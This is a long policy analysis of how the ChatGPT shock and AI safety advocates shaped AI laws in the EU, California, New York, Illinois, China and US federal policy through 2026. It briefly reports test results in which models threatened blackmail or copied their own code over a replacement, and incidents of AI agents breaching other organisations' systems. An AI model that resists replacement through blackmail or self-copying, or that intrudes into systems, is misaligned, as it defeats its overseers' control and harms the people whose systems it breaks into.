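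ChatGPT led senior politicians to pay more attention to general-purpose AI. Before its release, a Council working party and a few parliamentary committees handled the subject. Afterwards, prime ministers and chief executives argued about it in public. Some years earlier, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger had proposed limits on AI that people can't understand or control while he sat on the Commission's expert group, but nobody took him seriously. In October 2023 the negotiators were discussing models that "may not yet be fully understood". In Kingdon's terms, specialists had already been working on alternatives, and ChatGPT moved the problem much higher on the agenda.

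It is doubtful that the early clauses would have grown into binding duties without ChatGPT. The Council's position obliged the Commission to adapt the rules for general-purpose AI, but companies would have had another 18 months to lobby over the details, with little public attention. Members of Parliament were already interested and might have insisted on more, but they had also postponed the question, and the proposals of March 2023 were a direct response to chatbots.

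ChatGPT's release made supporters of strict rules more determined, but it also created some of the opposition. Investors gave the French company Mistral €105 million within weeks of its founding because they hoped for a European rival to OpenAI. Without the excitement over chatbots, France would have had less of an industry to protect. It had written the toughest of the Council's drafts before it had a company like Mistral.

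The EU would probably have had a law with some duty on general-purpose AI even if ChatGPT had appeared years later. That duty would have been vaguer, with more exemptions, and the law probably wouldn't have had a separate regime for the most powerful models. Given ChatGPT's release, binding rules for models would still have been very likely without the safety organisations, because many other people in Brussels wanted them. The dangers listed in those rules, and the threshold that triggers the heaviest duties, depended more on the safety advocates.

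### The rules in late 2026

Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

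The law leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Nearly a thousand people and organisations helped to draft it. Following the code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it obeys the law. Uuk counts more than twenty signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code instead of the law.

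Only the Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. By July 2026 it had more than 125 staff, including a unit for the dangers of the most capable models, and a panel of 60 independent scientists can warn it about a particular model. Officials created the office because of the new rules. During the 2023 negotiations, the Council of the EU told member states in a note that national regulators could supervise ordinary AI systems, but general-purpose models would need more central oversight.

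The EU amended the Act in 2026, mostly to give companies more time. The amendments, which took effect on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). During the negotiations, the Council of the EU (2026) was also working out how the AI Office and national regulators should share responsibility for products that a company builds on its own model. The starting date for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models did not change. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, the kind of product the Commission set out to regulate in 2021, now has until at least December 2027 to comply.

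## Would US states have passed frontier AI laws?

Congress has not passed rules like the EU's for general-purpose models, so the only American laws on frontier developers come from the states. California's law began with SB 294, an outline that state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco published in September 2023. It was an "intent bill", which legislators use to collect reactions before they write the full text.

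The outline covered models above some level of training computation. Their developers would have had to tell the state how they tested for dangers and what they would do if they found any. It also proposed audits, strong liability for harm, checks on cloud companies' customers, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, cites ChatGPT as proof of how far AI had come. It also says that Wiener's team consulted the Alignment Research Center, the safety non-profit that had tested GPT-4.

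Safety researchers were therefore involved before there was a first draft, and about six weeks before Biden signed his executive order. California later took the figure of 10^26 operations from the order, but not the idea of a compute threshold.

### SB 1047

Wiener says in the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) that he came to the subject when people he trusted at AI companies and start-ups asked to talk to him about safety. At a series of dinners and salons, they told him they were worried about relying on the companies' voluntary promises. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, the author's former girlfriend also explained AI risk to Wiener at his office, and months later she heard that he had been thinking hard about how to help.

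Wiener gives much of the credit to other people, so his account is fairly strong evidence that he wouldn't have written the bill unprompted. But the people he describes were mostly constituents who worked in the industry, not staff of campaign groups. If we remove only the organisations' policy work, some of those dinners would probably still have happened.

The organisations' role became clearer once there was a bill. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, had three sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that mainly wants the benefits of AI shared widely. Astral Codex Ten credits Economic Security California Action with the bill's CalCompute provision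 and guesses that somebody made a deal to combine the group's wish list with that of the other sponsors.

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen these rules.

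Wiener says he texted the 2023 outline to investors and technology executives, including people he expected to dislike it, and got almost no response. The full bill also attracted little attention for about three months, until some popular accounts on X attacked it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several trade associations and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer wrote that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Wiener answered that he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his.

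Wiener made large concessions, particularly to developers of open-source models. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement (Fortune, 2024). Elon Musk supported the bill, and the Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15.

### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objects that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He argues that this could create "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also writes that California can't wait for a catastrophe before acting and that "Safety protocols must be adopted".

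Newsom's stated concern about small models is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The expert group he appointed after the veto had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, and business groups quoted that warning in their letter about SB 53.

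The large difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 was in how much they demanded. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risk, and doesn't set a standard for those measures. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that SB 1047 had been a liability law, which "didn't fly", and that SB 53 is a transparency law.

Astral Codex Ten blames Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on donors. It mainly suspects the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. This is plausible, but it comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, and Newsom may simply have worried about driving a valuable industry out of the state.

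The Senate votes help to show that the obstacle was Governor Newsom. Senators gave SB 1047 final approval by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). *CA SB53* (LegiScan, 2025) records a vote of 29 to 8 for SB 53, so weakening the bill won over almost no senators. Whatever persuaded Newsom therefore explains most of the difference between no law in 2024 and a law in 2025.

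Part of the answer is the expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Wiener says two of the group's members had opposed SB 1047. He introduced SB 53 with only the two least controversial parts of the old bill, CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and waited for the group's report before adding the rest. The report, published in June 2025, supported transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. This let safety advocates cite experts they hadn't chosen, and let Newsom sign a bill that was in line with his own advisers' report.

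The group Newsom set up gives SB 53's duties a source outside the safety movement. But he set it up because he had just vetoed the movement's bill, SB 1047, and needed an alternative. Without that bill, he would not have had this reason to create the group. Its main recommendations also resemble Wiener's 2023 outline, which had already asked companies to disclose their safety plans.

SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and a newer safety group, the Secure AI Project. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 56 registered supporters. About a third are AI safety organisations (Encode appears three times under slightly different names). The others include unions, privacy groups and several organisations for parents and children. Anthropic is the only leading AI developer among the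 supporters, and no leading developer is listed as an opponent. The opponents were trade associations such as the Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber of Commerce and others opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further.

According to the same analysis, opponents won concessions from Wiener in the last weeks. He removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, even though the expert group had stressed independent evaluation. He also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped whistleblower protections for contractors.

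One surviving clause is especially good evidence of the advocates' influence. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A politician worried about deepfakes or layoffs would have had no reason to think of this. The expert group also discussed the danger, but the idea comes from people who worry about losing control of AI. Industry lobbying weakened the clause by making the summaries confidential.

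### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. State Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The table compares the New York and Illinois laws with Wiener's two bills.

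| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Published | Published | Published |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million, as first passed; $1 million, then $3 million, as signed | $1 million, then $3 million |

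New York's original penalties are exactly what SB 1047's percentages would give for a model whose training compute cost $100 million. New York's drafters seem to have started from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, though the match could be a coincidence. Wiener also says he works with New York legislators.

The Illinois law builds on California's and New York's, according to Dougherty (2026), a reporter at Capitol News Illinois, who also reports legislators' estimate that the three states together make up about 40% of the American AI market. The law firm Morrison Foerster likewise describes the Illinois law as modelled largely on the other two, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The three laws are therefore not three separate pieces of evidence. If California's law depended on safety advocates, so did much of New York's and Illinois's, whoever lobbied for them locally.

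Illinois did add a requirement that companies with more than $500 million in revenue hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, calls this a significant new obligation. Wiener had cut this requirement to get SB 53 passed. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, publicly supported the Illinois bill, as did Anthropic. Trade groups complained about liability and the lack of settled auditing standards. The Illinois House passed the bill with no votes against it (Varona 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*).

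### What states passed without the safety groups

American states don't need safety advocates to pass AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. The association wants Congress to override state laws, so it has a reason to make the number look large. A stricter definition of an AI bill might give a much lower total, but it would still include dozens of laws.

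When the association published its count in November 2025, SB 53 was the only state law about frontier developers, so they were the subject of fewer than one in a hundred of the laws it counted. California's other bills give a good idea of what the rest covered. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks". Latham & Watkins (2025) report that a year later he signed or vetoed more than a dozen bills besides SB 53, on subjects including companion chatbots, automated decisions, algorithmic pricing and deepfakes.

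Other states had similar priorities. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over the trade group's objections. Civil rights groups, unions, parents and actors had their own reasons to want such laws, and legislators could explain them to voters without referring to a technical threshold such as 10^26 operations.

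Wiener says that his constituents care less about AI than about housing or health care, and that their worries about AI include discrimination, lost jobs and chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. His interest in frontier models was unusual, and so was his district. Strangers who worked at AI companies thanked him in the street, and a legislator from Bakersfield would have heard from fewer such people.

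Without safety advocates, the states would probably still have passed well over a hundred AI laws by the end of 2025, but probably none that required a company to describe how it would stop its model from escaping human control.

### Would the frontier laws have come later anyway?

Because of the timing, advocates have a stronger claim to credit for the state laws than for the executive order. SB 53 became law almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and SB 315 more than three and a half years after. Public concern about AI had jumped in 2023 and then levelled off. The proposal survived a veto and a change of president, and the obvious explanation is that Wiener and the groups that stayed with him kept pushing for it. In *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), Economic Security California Action called the signing the end of a "multi-year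 campaign of advocacy". Campaigners usually say such things, but two of SB 53's three sponsors had also worked on the vetoed bill.

Of the four main reasons to think that frontier laws would have come without advocates, public support is the weakest. Californians favoured SB 1047 by 62% to 25% in a poll whose neutral wording the bill's supporters and opponents had agreed on. That support made it safe for legislators to vote yes, and the lopsided votes in three states suggest that few of them needed much persuading. But most proposals that poll well never become bills, and before September 2023 there was no draft text and no legislator who cared enough to carry one.

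The second reason is that companies came to accept the duties. Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 that it "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If the industry was already following these practices voluntarily, writing them into law was a small step that some legislator might have taken without help from campaigners. Companies that already published safety frameworks also had an interest in making their competitors do the same.

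However, the practices had come partly from the safety community. When Wiener published his outline in 2023, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, argued for requiring AI companies to have clear policies for spotting early signs of dangerous capabilities. Those policies later became the safety frameworks that SB 53 makes companies publish. Companies also seem to have accepted SB 53 partly because it was milder than SB 1047, which they had recently fought. Anthropic praised the new bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the old one.

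So although SB 1047 organised its opponents, as Leicht warned, it may also have made a weaker law acceptable to some of them.

The third reason, inaction in Congress, explains why the states acted first, but not what their laws contained. State Senator Scott Wiener argued in 2024 that California had to step in because Congress was "paralyzed" and the future of Biden's order was in doubt, according to his office. Congress had also failed to pass laws on deepfakes in elections and on automated hiring, and the states filled those gaps with very different laws.

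The last reason is news about AI itself, though its timing needs to be checked. When California's legislators voted on SB 53, the evidence that AI might escape control came from experiments. The Assembly committee's analysis describes two of them. In Anthropic's test, a Claude model was told that an engineer would soon replace it and was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail him. In a test by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, a model copied its own code over its planned replacement. So the events that legislators read about were partly the work of people who were looking for this danger.

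Real incidents came too late to influence most of the laws. Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026, the month before the Illinois legislature voted, could have helped the audit requirement pass. The attack on Hugging Face began five days after Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed the law. Of the state measures discussed here, only SB 813, another California AI law, was signed after the attack, in September 2026.

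Those events would have put strong pressure on the states by the second half of 2026, even without the earlier campaigns. This is impossible to test, but it seems likely that some state would then have passed a law on powerful models in 2026 or 2027. That law might have concentrated on cyberattacks and required companies to report them. Without the campaigns, California would have had no framework requirement in 2025, and Illinois would have had no tested law to copy. The advocates may therefore have made only a temporary difference to whether such laws existed, but they had a large effect on when the laws passed and what they required.

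### Who stopped the federal ban?

Congress or the courts can block state laws. The greatest threat to state frontier AI laws came in the summer of 2025, before the Senate dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the budget bill. California hadn't yet passed SB 53 and New York's governor hadn't signed the RAISE Act, so the moratorium could have stopped both.

Several groups had reasons to fight the moratorium:

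- Governors and state attorneys general wanted to protect their own powers. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against it, as did 40 attorneys general from both parties.
- Child-safety groups feared it would block laws on chatbots and social media.
- Musicians and other artists wanted to keep laws against AI copies of their voices, such as the one Tennessee had passed in 2024.
- Safety groups wanted to save the frontier bills.

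The last-minute intervention came from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. She had agreed to a shorter moratorium with exceptions for children and artists, then abandoned the deal and led the effort to remove the whole provision. She said the provision could let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives, but didn't mention catastrophic risk. After she changed sides, the moratorium's other supporters gave up and voted with her, so the 99 to 1 vote is weak evidence of how close the moratorium had come to passing.

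The safety groups campaigned hard and may have helped bring the other groups together. But every other group had its own motive and access to Republicans, and Blackburn's reasons match the concerns of parents and the Tennessee music industry. The Senate would probably have removed the moratorium even without the safety groups. If so, advocates for other causes saved the frontier laws almost by accident, because the moratorium was so broad that it also threatened the laws they cared about.

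### A narrower threat

Later federal attempts have been more selective. Besides ordering lawsuits, Trump's December 2025 executive order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

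Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's law, and the state gave in before any court had ruled. In May 2026 it replaced the law with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to notify people. SB 53 is still in force, possibly because its demands are modest. Companies that already published safety frameworks had little to gain by suing over a law that requires such frameworks.

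The FRONTIER Act was aimed more precisely at state frontier AI laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would have left in place state laws that protect children and most rules for companies that use AI.

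A bill that overrides only the frontier laws could split the coalition that won in 2025 and leave safety advocates with fewer allies to defend those laws. Parents' groups would keep their chatbot laws, and many governors would keep the powers they care about. In November 2026, the National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve state authority, but it wanted Washington to oversee national and international risks and the states to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own bill resembles SB 53, also thinks catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a federal matter, though he opposed the three-year ban.

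Both sides of the dispute are now funding election campaigns. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. All this came too late to affect SB 1047 and probably had little influence on SB 53. Leading the Future's targeting of Bores doesn't seem to have deterred Illinois legislators, who later passed the strictest of the three laws. The spending does show that some of the industry's richest investors think these laws are worth fighting.

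For now, the elections of November 2026 have probably done more to protect the state laws than either fund has. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and later that month Trahan published an outline of her rewritten FRONTIER Act, which would leave the stronger state laws in place. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

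## What happened where there was a shock without advocates, or advocates without a shock?

All four disputed policies came from places that had both the ChatGPT shock and organised safety advocates, so none of them shows what either cause does alone. China had the shock but few such advocates, and the United States had advocates before the shock. The table adds three American cases in which both were present but the result was different.

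| | Few safety advocates | Organised safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| No public shock | China's rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) | GPT-3 (2020): no public response; US controls on chip exports (October 2022) |
| Shock | China's rules on generative AI (2023) | Congress (2023–24): no frontier law; DeepSeek (January 2025): calls to compete; federal response to the events of 2026: mostly voluntary measures |

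Some of these placements are debatable. The officials behind the chip controls were not campaigners, and the advocates in 2026 had little access to the Trump administration.

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, led the work on three sets of binding rules.

| Subject | In force | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Platforms register influential algorithms, promote "mainstream" values, let users switch off personal recommendations, and avoid addicting or overcharging them |
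| Synthetic media, including deepfakes | 10 January 2023 | Providers label artificial content, check users' identities and prevent fake news |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Output upholds "core socialist values"; training data is lawful; services that could sway public opinion register and pass a security assessment |

ChatGPT can't have caused the first two sets of rules. The regulator published a draft of the synthetic media rules in January 2022, and the final text is dated 25 November, five days before OpenAI released the chatbot. The generative AI rules, however, were a reaction to the new chatbots. The regulator published a draft in April 2023 and the final version in July, five months before the EU agreed on its own rules for general-purpose models.

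The regulator could move fast because it already had a registry for algorithms and a system of security assessments, and it applied both to chatbots. In Kingdon's terms, it had its own alternatives ready. It also made some concessions to industry between the April draft and the final rules in July. The final rules exempt research and products that the Chinese public can't use, and they ask providers to improve the accuracy of their output, whereas the draft required it to be true.

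None of the three sets a compute threshold or requires tests for help with weapons. A more detailed technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks for Chinese companies to look for, beginning with violations of socialist values, then discrimination, unfair business practices and infringements of people's rights. Companies check samples of their training data and ask the model at least 2,000 test questions. The introduction also tells them to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for help with biological weapons, but these dangers are not among the 31.

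So the reader who pointed Barnett to China was right that governments will regulate AI without pressure from people worried about catastrophe, but the Chinese rules are very different from section 4 of Biden's order.

Some people in China were worried about AI. A state standards institute said in a 2018 white paper that authorities must regulate and assess AI systems that could threaten humans, and another official paper warned a year later about algorithms that improve themselves. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University signed the extinction statement in 2023. That July, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. In September 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee included loss of human control in a voluntary framework on AI safety.

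These people were eminent and had access to officials, but their fears appeared only in voluntary documents and in the introduction of a standard. One reason may be that China had no equivalent of the Center for AI Safety, with staff paid to write legal provisions that address such fears. Another is that the regulator's job is to control information, so a chatbot that says the wrong thing about the Communist Party is an urgent problem for it.

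That second reason doesn't apply to a democratic government, which has no censorship system to extend to chatbots, so the speed of China's response is weak evidence of how fast Washington would have moved without advocates. It is better evidence of what American rules would have covered. China's officials regulated what they were already worried about, and American officials without advocates might have done the same, focusing on discrimination and fraud instead of political speech.

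### GPT-3 and the chip controls

OpenAI described GPT-3, a much larger language model than its predecessor, in May 2020. It could write plausible articles and simple computer code. Researchers were impressed, but developers had to apply for access and the public had no chatbot to try. The Future of Life Institute and CSET already existed, so Washington had both news about AI capabilities and organisations that cared about it. Even so, no wave of hearings, summits or bills followed like the one in 2023.

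Ben Buchanan, who later advised Biden on AI, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that GPT-3 appeared during the Covid pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's murder. The lack of a free product probably explains the public's indifference better than competition for attention does, because ChatGPT's first version was based on a descendant of GPT-3 and the public reaction to it was enormous.

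GPT-3 did influence specialists. Buchanan says it confirmed what he had learned from a paper earlier in 2020, co-written by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The paper was about scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model improves as developers give it more computing power, data and parameters. If the formulas held, whoever had the most computing power would have the best AI. Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power.

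He joined the White House in 2021 along with several people who thought the same, including Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan. They spent 2021 and 2022 persuading the rest of the government. Buchanan credits Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, with hearing them out while others were occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

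This is the best evidence that major AI policy doesn't need a public shock, though it's harder to say what led to the controls. Several of the group, including Buchanan, came from CSET, which was funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, so a critic could call the controls a success for advocates. But the group officially justified them by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Buchanan says the policy made sense without any belief in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. He thinks the group prevailed because of its technical knowledge, and recalls that he and others had "worked out" the theory in writing by 2020.

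Rivalry with China would have produced some restrictions anyway. Trump's first administration had cut the telecoms company Huawei off from many chips and pressed the Netherlands to block sales of its best chipmaking machines to China. The experts added a specific target. The 2022 rule covered chips that both calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with other chips. Training a large model requires that combination, but a government that only wanted to hurt Huawei would have had no reason to base its restrictions on it.

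I would therefore expect chip controls without CSET, but later ones, or ones with a different aim.

 Buchanan's own account can't settle the matter, since he was one of the policy's designers and now advises Anthropic, which supports the controls.

The controls were also easier to make quietly, because the Commerce Department already had the legal power and didn't need a vote in Congress. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, still objected strongly and has lobbied against them. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped.

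A scandal at Nvidia in November 2026, involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, then gave both parties a reason to tighten the rules. Members of Congress had several bills ready and began trying to attach them to the annual defence bill. One would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The scandal had nothing to do with AI's capabilities, but it created an opportunity to advance proposals that specialists had been working on for years.

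### Congress in 2023 and 2024

Congress had the same shock as the White House and heard from the same advocates. In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for advanced models, much as Altman had requested. Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate, held nine closed forums that autumn, one of which partly covered "doomsday scenarios". In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators published a plan for overseeing models that could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks.

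None of this became law. Schumer's group published a "roadmap" in May 2024 that recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI and left most of the rules to committees. A bill to give the American safety institute a permanent legal basis passed the Senate Commerce Committee that July but never got a vote in the full Senate.

A shock and advocates were therefore not enough to produce a law, even with sympathetic senators from both parties. The most likely explanation is that a law needed many more people to agree. Biden could sign an executive order on his own, but a law had to pass a Republican House and a Democratic Senate, where it would usually need 60 of the 100 votes. That Congress passed unusually few laws on any subject. The order may also have made a law seem less urgent.

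Despite this failure, the advocates may have influenced Congress by raising the chance of a law from very low to low. The failure counts against Barnett's expectation of a strong response by default, at least for a legislature with so many ways to block a bill.

### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming. Anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

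Most American politicians concluded from R1 that China was catching up. A safety advocate could have drawn another alarming lesson, that nobody can withdraw a powerful model once its weights are public. In February JD Vance, the vice president, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Amodei argued that R1 made chip controls more important. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia banned it from government devices as a security risk.

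R1 didn't start the American turn away from regulation. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day the model came out. Three days later, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts, he signed another order to remove barriers to AI development. Both orders came before the fall in Nvidia's shares. But R1 gave the new policy a simple justification, the need to keep up with a rival, and its effect shows that attention to AI can make safety rules less likely. The earthquakes Birkland studied created no similar pressure to weaken building codes.

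### Mythos and the order of June 2026

The Trump administration changed course in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Three days later, according to GZERO Media, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss the threat to banks.

At the time, the administration was fighting Anthropic in court. It had labelled the company a national security threat after Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology (Fortune, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rarely dealt with AI, but Bessent's worries about banks persuaded her to help reopen communication with Anthropic (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). Officials met Amodei on 17 April. By early May, the Commerce Department had signed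 agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

So the officials who moved the White House were worried about banks being hacked, and they had learned of the danger from a company. That is close to what Barnett predicted, since a capable model frightened a government that had set out to deregulate AI. But Anthropic is an unusual company whose founders included safety researchers. Another developer with the same model might have quietly fixed the worst problems and started selling it.

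The method was also older than Mythos. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the Biden administration had set up the testing process, modeled on safety institutes abroad. The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind. If advocates helped create the institutes, they also helped prepare the testing process that a hostile administration turned to two years later.

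Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump had taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model. The order he signed on 2 June gives it up to 30 days, which *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026) describes as a compromise between factions inside the administration.

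The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is much narrower than Biden's order:

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access before release |
| Which models | Above 10^26 operations | Those that pass a classified test of cyber capabilities |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
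| Who decides which models count | Commerce Department | Director of the National Security Agency |

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, were still in charge.

In August, officials agreed on the details with the leading companies at the White House and decided not to publish them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the arrangement seems to leave out models that anyone can download. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules and was not part of the talks, protested that the public couldn't see the rulebook.

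This makes the order the closest American example of a shock without advocates. It suggests that a government in this position will test powerful models, but only for the danger that caused the shock. A different president with the same advisers might have gone further, so some of the difference from Biden's order comes from Trump's dislike of regulation.

### The summer's breaches and the September accord

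After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had breached other organisations' systems in tests. The advocates' most speculative-sounding warning had been about AI escaping its developers' control, and now they could cite real incidents.

Members of Congress introduced bills, but none came to a vote. By mid-September the Senate had three: a "kill switch" bill from the Republican John Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Hawley. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that none of them had a timetable. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on theirs, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But Trump still opposed regulation, and Roll Call's *AI threats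 confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes consensus as elusive.

The White House's response, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, originated with Meta. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they talked about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles that the whole industry could accept and sent a draft to other executives, according to NDTV's retelling, *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Trump and six companies signed the accord on 29 September.

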